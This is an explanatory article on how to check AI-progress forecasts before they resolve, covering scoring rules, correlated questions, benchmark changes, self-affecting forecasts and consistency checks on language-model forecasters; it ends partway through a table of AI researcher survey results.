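# Checking near-term and mid-term AI forecasts before their outcomes are known

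## What it means to check a forecast before its date arrives

Forecasting AI progress means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, how widely people will use them and what effects they will have, usually with a probability or a date attached. Forecasters may survey experts, run prediction markets, or extend trends in computing power or test scores, and many combine these methods with judgment. A forecast is easy to grade once its date has passed, but governments, companies and research funders act on forecasts well before then, so they need a way to tell better forecasts from worse ones. Gathering evidence on whether a forecast, a forecaster or a forecasting method deserves trust is usually called validation.

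On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this milestone as roughly the point when a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with a team of the best humans and no AI. A week later, the blogger Zvi put the chance below 50%, though not far below, in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

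Nobody can grade either of them yet, but a careful reader can already check a good deal. The definition depends on what a company would prefer, and companies do not publish such preferences, so it is unclear who will decide whether the milestone has come. The forecast also relies on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic now makes AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and at the low end of that range the case for 2027 is much weaker. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave the milestone only even odds of arriving before 2029. The same people have also made earlier predictions, some of which can now be graded. These facts do not settle the outcome, but they help a reader decide how much weight to give the forecast in, say, next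 year's budget.

### What makes a forecast checkable

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date when people should learn the outcome. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) call forecasts of under two years near-term, those of two to five years mid-term, and longer ones long-term. The prediction about AI researchers appeared less than fourteen months before its date, so it is near-term.

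Resolution is the decision, under rules fixed in advance, about what the outcome was. Without such rules, everyone can claim success once the date has passed. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) raises this problem about the *State of AI Report 2026*, whose last prediction is just "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence). The omission is unfortunate because the report's author is one of the few who grade their own predictions every year. He counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

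The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly geopolitical ones). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI more carefully, as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The question still resolves by opinion, because AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agree that it has. The panel's vote may be wrong, but forecasters know beforehand what they are forecasting.

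A forecast needs a clear target. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, adds that the observations must also be comparable over time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which AI systems are scored, so a predicted score loses much of its meaning if the tasks or the scoring change before the forecast's date.

Forecasters are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, not of a single forecast. It also isn't enough to make forecasts useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30% of days and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster should therefore also beat a baseline,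 which is a simple forecast such as "no change" or "the trend continues".

The institute's survey of April and May 2026 supplies an example. It asked for the length of the longest software tasks, measured by the time a human expert needs, that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, which is therefore the "no change" forecast. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. "No change" was already wrong by half, and the public's median was already too low, with more than seven months to go. (A baseline that extended the recent trend would have been harder to beat.)

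### Two scoring rules

Suppose Ann gives an unlikely event a 2% chance, Ben gives it 9%, and it happens. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a lower score is better.

- Ann: (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96
- Ben: (0.09 − 1)² = 0.83

Both Brier scores are very bad and fairly close together. Yet Ben gave the event 4.5 times the probability that Ann did, which could matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to insure against it. The log score shows this difference more clearly. It is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so Ann gets ln 0.02 = −3.91 and Ben gets ln 0.09 = −2.41, where closer to zero is better. The gap of 1.50 is ln 4.5. The log score also penalizes confident errors most heavily. A person who had said 0% would score minus infinity, while a Brier score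 cannot be worse than 1.

Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term on the right is due to luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for error, which is zero only when p = q. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) build their proposed forecasting contests around this property, so that forecasters do best by reporting their honest best guess.

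One outcome still cannot show whose probability was better. If the event had not happened, Ann would have scored better under both rules. If events of this sort occur 9 times in 100, the average Brier score over many of them would be 0.082 for Ben and 0.087 for Ann, a difference too small to detect from a handful of questions. Average log scores, −0.30 for Ben and −0.37 for Ann, separate the two somewhat better. Under either rule, a checker needs many resolved questions, and AI forecasting has few independent outcomes.

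### A forecast, a forecaster and a method

Checking a single forecast mostly means examining its wording, its assumptions and its consistency with the forecaster's other statements. Its eventual score will be just one number that depends a lot on luck.

The main evidence about a forecaster is their track record, the scored set of their earlier forecasts, but their revisions are informative too. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and they consider the change a healthy response to evidence. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November he expected a superhuman researcher in 2027. These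 dates are for different milestones, so they do not form a single series, but they do show that he reacts strongly to new data. A reader can check whether the data justified each revision.

A method is a procedure that other people can repeat and test without knowing anything about its inventor, such as extending METR's trend in task length until it reaches some threshold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) criticised their own version of this method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They could not say which task length would mark the automation of coding, or whether any finite length would, and disagreement about how steeply the trend curves upward could produce vastly different dates. So they added two alternatives, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and one based on revenue. All three methods set the same quantity in the same larger model, so agreement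 among them would not test the rest of that model.

### The 2020 Delphi study

Specialists were asking for better validation well before the recent increase in forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues based their research agenda on a Delphi study, a survey in which participants see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. They invited 32 experts, mostly from economics, technology forecasting and AI forecasting. Fifteen took part and suggested questions the field should prioritise. The researchers combined the answers into a list, and 12 of the 15 then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

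The question "How do we best validate forecasts of AI progress" ranked first for importance, with a mean of 4.62, and scored 3.84 for feasibility. The question of how effective long-term forecasting can be scored 4.10 for importance and 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score on the list.

Validation's first place in importance is less certain than the ranking suggests, because raters could skip items and only eight scored it. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.74, which gives a standard error of about 0.26. The runner-up, on using forecasts to inform decision makers, scored 4.54. Five of the fifteen participants had not published on the subject and came from forecasting platform development, so they had their own reasons to care about scoring. The paper also calls validation the most feasible question at one point, although seven others scored higher on feasibility in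 its own figures. The feasibility gap between validation and long-term forecasting is much more reliable, at 1.7 points, which is several times the standard error of either mean. These experts thought that validating forecasts was feasible and that learning how well long-range forecasting works was very hard.

### Why shorter horizons need checking of their own

Gruetzemacher and colleagues want researchers to validate near-term and mid-term forecasts as well as long-term ones, even though the winning item did not mention shorter horizons and was listed under the question about long-term forecasting. The aim is to compare forecasting methods and to see which parts of AI are easier to predict.

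A more practical reason to check forecasts early is that people already rely on them. Sarma and colleagues warn that decision makers are acting on forecasting methods still in their infancy. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity by 2030 and to assist in 18% of US work hours. A company planning power stations cannot wait until 2030 to learn whether the electricity forecast was any good. Karger and colleagues argue that better foresight would be very valuable even if all the gains fell within a planning horizon of one to five years. They think the most useful forecasters are probably those who update quickly and guide small, timely policy changes, rather than long-range visionaries.

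Short-term forecasts, unlike forecasts for 2050, also give feedback while there is still time to use it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to eighteen months. This rule is based on a single period of unusually fast progress and may not hold in a slower one, but new results will test it within a year or two.

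As Sarma and colleagues observe, AGI has not arrived, so no one has a record of predicting it. For forecasts that distant, a record on shorter-term questions may be the only one available. Whether success on short-term questions carries over to long-term ones is a separate and difficult problem.

The main objection is that the easiest questions to check may matter least. Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, in which questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are often of doubtful importance, while the important ones may take decades. Critics dismissed the first forecasting tournaments as trivia contests for this reason. The worry has grown as machines have taken up forecasting. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But policymakers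 often need to know how an outcome would change if they acted differently. AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

This is a good argument against choosing questions for their convenience, but a weaker one against checking shorter forecasts at all, since some are plainly important. Few people will call it trivial if an AI system replaces every researcher at a leading company in 2027, but a question about whether that has happened would be hard to resolve. Karger and colleagues recommend mixing questions that resolve cleanly but whose relevance is uncertain with questions that are clearly relevant but hard to resolve. The available checks suit different kinds of questions in that mixture, and some can start years before others.

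| Check | When someone can first apply it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | As soon as a forecaster has stated two or more related probabilities | Whether the forecasts can all be right together |
| Backtest: forecasting past events using only what people knew before them | As soon as the method is explicit and past data exist | The method |
| Graded track record | Once earlier forecasts resolve, with provisional grades sooner | The forecaster or the method |
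| Tournament on shared questions | When the first questions resolve, often within months | Forecasters against one another and against a baseline |
| Proxy event: an earlier, observable event that bears on the later outcome | When the earlier event happens or fails to happen | The longer forecast, as far as the two events are linked |
| Proxy score: comparison with other people's forecasts | Within days | Closeness to the judgment of a chosen group |

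## Why forecasts of AI progress are hard to check

In a survey by the AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, compares their forecasts with what happened. The survey had eleven questions: five about benchmark scores, four about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its own models' dangers, one about revenue and one about public concern. The outcome of one question was never determined, so the 421 people's forecasts can be checked against only ten outcomes.

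### One advance moves many outcomes

When OpenAI announced its model o3, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, rose from 55% to 71.7%. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to about 24%. Anyone who had anticipated o3 would have looked good on both questions because of that one correct prediction.

The usual way to allow for this is to calculate an effective sample size. Suppose n results all have variance σ² and every pair of them has correlation r. The variance of their average is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, whereas independent results would give σ²/n. So the n correlated results carry as much information as this many independent ones:

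n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If n questions have a correlation of r with each other, they provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent questions. For 40 questions with a correlation of 0.3, that is 40/12.7, or about 3. The formula can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here, so adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, and even 400 would be equivalent to only about 3 independent questions.

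The 0.3 is just an illustration. Comparing two forecasters requires knowing how strongly a lead on one question correlates with a lead on another, but the published correlations measure how similarly different benchmarks rank AI models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median of 0.73, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites averages of 0.56 and 0.73 from earlier studies, and in *One Capability or Many?* (2026) a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores. These correlations are high partly because, as Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Forecasters already know that newer models are better, so their scores depend on surprises, which may be less correlated than the benchmarks themselves.

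Most recent surprises, though, have been that AI progressed faster than forecast. Todd checked five of his own formal forecasts and found that the two outside his stated ranges were both much too slow. He attributes his early errors to a judgment that affected several forecasts. In early 2025, he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often put his numbers halfway between the faster and slower trends.

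Forecasters can also benefit from gambling when questions are correlated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who thinks the next US presidential election is a toss-up but answers every question about 2025 politics as if one side had already won. This person does extremely well half the time and is much more likely to come top than a calibrated forecaster. Someone unsure whether fast AI progress will continue could likewise answer a set of benchmark questions as if it were certain to. Asking what is effectively the same question twice also gives it more weight in a forecaster's measured accuracy, as *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) describes.

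A set of forecasting questions provides more evidence when it covers unrelated subjects. If 40 questions fall into ten unrelated groups of four, with a correlation of 0.3 only inside each group, they are worth about 21 independent questions, compared with about 3 if all 40 were correlated at 0.3. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, treats its questions as independent. It acknowledges that this may overstate confidence in its results, but cites the variety of its subjects as some reassurance. A tournament about AI progress has much less variety.

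### Skill is small beside luck

Even independent questions separate good forecasters slowly. Suppose Ann gives 60% to every event on a long list, Ben gives 40%, and 55% of such events happen. On each question one of them gets a Brier score of 0.16 and the other 0.36, so the difference is always 0.2 in somebody's favour. Ann is truly better, but only by

(0.40 − 0.55)² − (0.60 − 0.55)² = 0.0225 − 0.0025 = 0.02.

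The standard deviation of the difference on a single question is about 0.2, ten times Ann's real advantage. Over n questions the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√n. For the expected gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, they need

n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384 questions.

Even with 384 questions, Ann has only about an even chance of passing the threshold, because luck is as likely to shrink her lead as to widen it. Raising her chance to 80% would take about 785 questions.

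A common rule of thumb is that about 100 questions are enough to tell skilled forecasters from lucky ones. The two figures differ mostly because they assume different gaps between forecasters. Doubling the gap cuts the required number of questions to a quarter, so if Ann were better by 0.04, with the same standard deviation, 96 questions would be enough. A hundred questions may well be enough to pick exceptional forecasters out of a general crowd, but not to rank two good ones.

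If a reader only wants Ann to be ahead, not significantly ahead, 100 questions work fairly well even with the gap of 0.02. She leads about 82% of the time, ties 5% and trails 13%. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 100-question contests between forecasters whose typical errors were 20 and 25 percentage points, a gap of about 0.02 in Brier score. The better one won 76% of the time. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation of a perfect forecaster competing against noisier ones on independent questions. With 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill produced a significant result less than half the time. With 50, a forecaster who was wrong by 6.5 points on average beat the perfect one in about 24% of contests.

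Choosing the winner of a large contest is riskier still. Aldous also simulated 300 contestants with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The most accurate contestants never won, because they all gave nearly the same, nearly correct probabilities and so got nearly the same score, while a few of the many weaker contestants erred in lucky directions. The effect is milder if even the best contestants make sizeable errors. Aldous notes that the model leaves out real forecasters' tendency to make the same mistakes as each other.

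Adding more forecasters doesn't make up for having few outcomes to check. Epoch AI compared survey participants who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate on the questions about benchmarks, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.39). With ten thousand participants it might have been significant, but it would still have rested on five benchmarks in one year.

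Correlation between questions makes a large enough sample much harder to get. If every pair of questions has correlation r, the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, so Ann and Ben can never reach 384 if r is above 0.0026. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes and resolves large numbers of forecasting questions automatically. This could provide hundreds of questions about the world in general, but hundreds of questions about next year's AI models would be correlated, because most of the answers would depend on how good those models are.

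### Benchmarks change before the date arrives

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a second version. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Models kept roughly the same ranking, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported higher scores across the board.

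This matters for anyone who had forecast a score on the old version. In August 2025 or soon after, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. His 2026 forecast was clearly too low on either version, since models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. His 2030 forecast is harder to judge because the original test had so many faulty problems that a perfect mathematician would probably have scored well below 97%. On that version, the forecast might never have come true, however good AI became.

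When a score is close to a forecast's threshold, correcting the benchmark can change the result. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, launched in January 2025, its makers wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) put the best score at 48.4% on 12 February 2026. But *HLE-Verified*, a corrected version of the exam, raised the scores of seven leading models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. A forecast question about passing 50% by mid-February would have resolved "no" on the original exam and quite possibly "yes" on the corrected one. The original had also changed in April 2025, when its makers removed faulty questions and ones that a web search could answer, and replaced some of them, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*.

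Several questions in the 2025 survey ran into this sort of trouble:

- OSWorld, a benchmark of computer-use tasks, changed most of its tasks in July, and about a tenth of them rely on live web pages. Epoch AI also had to raise its end-of-year figure from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its review. The median forecast was 60%.
- OpenAI dropped "persuasion" from its list of tracked risks in April, so nobody could resolve the question about its rating.
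- The survey's starting figure for FrontierMath, about 25%, came from OpenAI's own test of o3. Epoch AI, whose results settled the question, got at most 18.7% for the same model. The median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right (the result was 40.7%), but forecasters had started from a number on a different scale, so part of their success may be luck.

Scores also depend on how the tester runs the test. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI lets a model use a Python tool and up to a million tokens (short pieces of text) per problem. A tester with a different budget could get a different score from the same model. The rule for counting correct answers can also change the score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave models simple questions in groups of four variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to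 be right consistently across repeated attempts and variants. A forecast that a model will reach 95% on this test could therefore be right under one counting rule and wrong under the other.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores come so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguish between models. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, gives the example of MMLU, an older test with scores above 90%. Researchers respond by building harder tests, such as the 68 unsolved problems in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). But a new test has no past scores, so forecasters have no trend to use as a baseline.

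Combining many benchmarks into one scale is a partial remedy, because the scale can outlast any single benchmark. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks and estimates how hard each one is from the results of models that took several of them. The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it may revise these values as it adds models and benchmarks, so anyone who forecasts a score of 170 should say which calibration they mean.

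### Nobody agrees on a test for human-level AI

Many people care less about benchmarks than about when AI will match humans, but they don't agree on how to measure that. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* reports that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI" precisely. The 2025 survey asked about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work and requires AI to do only most other tasks. Automating the rest could take a long time. Obsolete's *In Defense of “Artificial Intelligence”* argues that the practical difference between automating 99.9% of a process and all of it can be vast. Two forecasters using different definitions could therefore give dates many years apart and both be right.

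Some forecasts avoid this problem because they are about something easier to observe. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who expects one or more companies to claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, that they have created AGI. It is easy to check whether a company has made that claim, but a company could make it without any change in what AI can do. A benchmark score is more objective, but Scale AI, which helped make the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, says that a high score on it would not by itself suggest AGI.

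Near-term results are limited evidence about longer-term forecasts. Epoch AI notes that people may expect human-level AI to take decades because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it, not because they expect benchmark scores to rise slowly. They could therefore predict the same scores for the next three years as someone who expects human-level AI soon. Grading those predictions would show how well both understand benchmarks, but not who is right about human-level AI.

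Sempere suggests asking several overlapping questions, each with its own definition, and combining the answers into an index. The index captures a vague idea better than any single question, but it takes more work, is tedious for forecasters, and doesn't give a simple yes-or-no answer.

### Forecasts and policy can change the outcome

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

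If governments adopt policies that delay AI development, earlier forecasts become hard to grade. Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies wait 90 days and the milestone comes in February 2028, some people will say the forecast was wrong, while others will say its assumption didn't hold. The answer depends on whether 90 days is "substantial".

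An unconditional forecast avoids this argument but mixes two judgments. Say a forecaster gives the milestone a 60% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 30% chance. The overall probability is

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48.

A forecaster might give a milestone a 48% chance overall and a 60% chance if there is no slowdown. If there is a slowdown and the milestone doesn't arrive, anyone can score the 48% forecast, but the 60% forecast can never be tested. The 60% forecast is probably the one that matters most to the people deciding whether to slow down.

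A forecast may also affect what happens. Sempere mentions the "prevention paradox", in which a high estimate of some risk leads people to reduce it, so the estimate looks exaggerated. Suppose that publishing a probability p for a disaster prompts enough precautions to make the true probability 0.8 − 0.6p. Publishing 80% would lower it to 32%. Only a forecast of 50% would still be accurate after publication, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. To be accurate, a forecaster would have to predict the reaction as well as the danger. The 80% forecast would reduce the danger more than the 50% forecast, but it would score worse on average.

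Publicizing a forecast can make it more likely to come true. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned of imminent AGI sped up the development they wanted to slow down, because they gave AI companies free advertising and made governments eager for the technology. This plausibly happened to some extent, but Marcus doesn't measure the effect, and nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the warnings.

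### Fixing the comparison before the results

Some of these problems get worse because people choose how to compare forecasters after seeing the results, when they can usually find a scoring method that favours whichever forecaster they prefer. The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in 2024 in which AI bots competed with one another and with professional forecasters. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* proposes settling the whole method before collecting any data.

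In the tournament's interim results, a bot's rank could change a lot depending on how Metaculus scored it. One bot rose from 13th to 6th place when Metaculus gave related questions less weight, and another fell from 18th to 36th. A third was 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot with the professionals on the questions both had answered. Metaculus attributes such differences mostly to noise.

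Its method compares two forecasters only on questions that both answered, and a question counts for less if it is related to others. Each question in a group of N logically related ones gets the weight

log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1).

Metaculus counts three related questions as 1.5, and 64 as about 6. It divides the weighted average difference by a standard error based on the total weight, not the raw number of questions, which makes it harder to reach significance. If a question closes early and could only have done so as "yes", Metaculus doesn't count it until its planned date.

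Metaculus also limits the number of comparisons, because a long list of bots will produce a few impressive records by chance. Similarly, if someone tosses each of 100 fair coins five times, about three will land heads every time. Metaculus therefore chooses a team of the best bots using only questions the professionals did not answer. It then makes a single comparison between the team's median forecast and the professionals' median, using the questions the professionals did answer.

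Fixing all these rules in advance prevents anyone from picking a flattering score, and making only one comparison removes most of the risk of choosing a bot that was merely lucky. If the rules also specify each benchmark's version, who runs the test and the computing budget, they can prevent many disputes about changes in how performance is measured, though they can't ensure that a benchmark stays in use. They also don't provide more outcomes or a test for human-level AI, or stop governments from acting on a forecast.

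Metaculus's question weights only partly account for correlation between questions, since Metaculus concedes that reasonable people may disagree about them. Its formula is for questions with an obvious logical link, such as whether a number will pass 1, whether it will pass 2 and whether it will pass 3. The links between AI questions are often less obvious. For example, someone setting weights before o3 appeared might well have treated a programming benchmark and a mathematics benchmark as unrelated.

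## Checking a forecast against itself

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030. At least one of these numbers is wrong, because if AGI arrives by 2028, it will also have arrived by 2030. A reader can check for errors like this on the day a forecast comes out, without knowing anything about AI.

### The rules, and the price of breaking one

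A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability theory. These are the most useful ones for AI forecasts:

| Rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites add up to 1 | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 60% that a milestone arrives by 2028 means 40% that it doesn't |
| If A implies B, then B is at least as likely | P(A) ≤ P(B) | "By 2028" cannot be likelier than "by 2030" |
| Joint probabilities multiply | P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 50% for automated coding, and 60% for automated research if coding is automated, means 30% for both |
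| An overall probability is an average of conditional ones | P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B) | 70% if a new kind of chip works and 30% if it doesn't, at even odds of its working, means 50% |
| An overlap has limits | P(A) + P(B) − 1 ≤ P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B) | 80% and 70% mean that both happen with a chance between 50% and 70% |

The multiplication rule is easy to break when a forecast is written as a story. Someone who gives each of five steps in a scenario a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, must give the whole scenario a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

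Anyone willing to bet on incoherent probabilities would lose money. Suppose the forecaster who gave 40% and 30% will buy or sell tickets at those odds, and each ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by the date on it. An opponent sells the forecaster a 2028 ticket for 40 cents and buys a 2030 ticket from the forecaster for 30 cents.

- If AGI arrives by the end of 2028, both tickets pay $1 and the payments cancel. The forecaster loses 10 cents.
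- If it arrives in 2029 or 2030, only the opponent's ticket pays. The forecaster loses $1.10.
- If it arrives later or never, neither ticket pays. The forecaster loses 10 cents.

Few forecasters would accept such bets, but the same mistake also makes their forecasts less accurate. If the forecaster changed both numbers to 35%, the sum of the two Brier scores would fall from 0.85 to 0.845 in the first case, from 0.65 to 0.545 in the second and from 0.25 to 0.245 in the last. The forecaster would do better in every case without learning anything new about AI, though the guaranteed gain is only 0.005.

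A coherent forecast can still be entirely wrong. If one person gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2028 and 2% by 2030, and another gives it 90% and 95%, both sets of forecasts satisfy every rule in the table. A violation proves that something is wrong with a set of forecasts, but finding none is, on its own, very weak evidence that the forecasts are good.

### Do consistent forecasters score better?

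Passing a consistency check might be stronger evidence for a forecast if consistent forecasters also tended to be accurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this on AI forecasters. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles. All of the questions resolved between May and August 2024. A language model turned them into groups of logically related questions, such as a question and its negation. Each forecaster answered every question separately, so it could not adjust one answer to fit another.

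To measure a violation, they calculate the profit that an opponent could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The payoffs follow the log score, so this profit is also the amount by which some coherent set of probabilities would beat the forecaster's total log score, whatever happens. For an event with probability p and its negation with probability q, the formula is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

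A forecaster who gives 50% to "yes" and 60% to "no" has a violation of about 0.01, and would gain roughly that much by changing the answers to 45% and 55%. A forecaster who gives 89% to "yes" and 1% to "no" also misses a total of 100% by ten points, but has a violation of 0.057, because the log score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if it scores 0.01 or above. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on the questions from forecasting sites and 27% of the checks in which one event implies another.

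They then compared each forecaster's average violation with its Brier score. A positive correlation means less consistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate.

| What they compared with the Brier score | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Violations of the same rule with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
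| Violations between a question and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Violations across all ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU, a general test of knowledge | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The last row makes the overall result less impressive. Better models are better at most things, and a model's exam score predicted its forecasting performance nearly as well as all ten checks together. A different measure of violations, based on standard deviations, did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66 for all ten checks. The conditional check looks much more useful. Its correlation of 0.92 probably overstates how well it works, since it is the highest of many, but the check did well on both sets of questions and with both measures. The researchers also acknowledge that their selection of forecasters was quite limited.

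A forecaster who answers 50% to every question would pass seven of the ten checks. It would fail the two conditional checks in the table, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%, and one check on the probability that at least one of two events happens. On the news questions, these three checks had the highest correlations with accuracy under the betting measure. It therefore makes sense to concentrate on checks that a forecaster can't pass by repeating one number.

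Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that asks a model several related questions, finds the coherent probabilities a bettor could use to profit most against the model's answers, and reports those instead. The system became more consistent on the rules used to correct it, but not reliably on others, and its Brier scores did not reliably improve. This fits the AGI example, in which correcting the numbers guaranteed only a tiny gain. If people selected forecasters for their consistency, developers could fix the inconsistencies without improving bad judgment.

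These checks are appealing because they can be run at any horizon. The same researchers wrote 900 questions that resolve in or before 2028 and turned them into 3,000 checks, which anyone could use immediately to compare forecasters. But the correlations with accuracy came from questions that had resolved within months, and the researchers only hypothesize that they extend to longer horizons. People can test that hypothesis when the 2028 questions resolve.

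In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) later used the checks on a small model they had trained on about 52,000 questions drawn from news articles. They rewarded the model for correct answers and well-judged probabilities, not for consistency, but its long-term predictions still became much more consistent. Practice at forecasting therefore seems to make a model more consistent, although enforcing consistency added little forecasting skill. Nobody yet knows whether the model's long-term predictions also became more accurate.

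### What surveys of AI researchers reveal

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues since 2016. The newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, asked them in December 2024 and came out in September 2026. The surveys ask when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and also when all occupations will become fully automatable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results up to 2023, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the latest ones. These are the years by which the researchers collectively saw a 50% chance:

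| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
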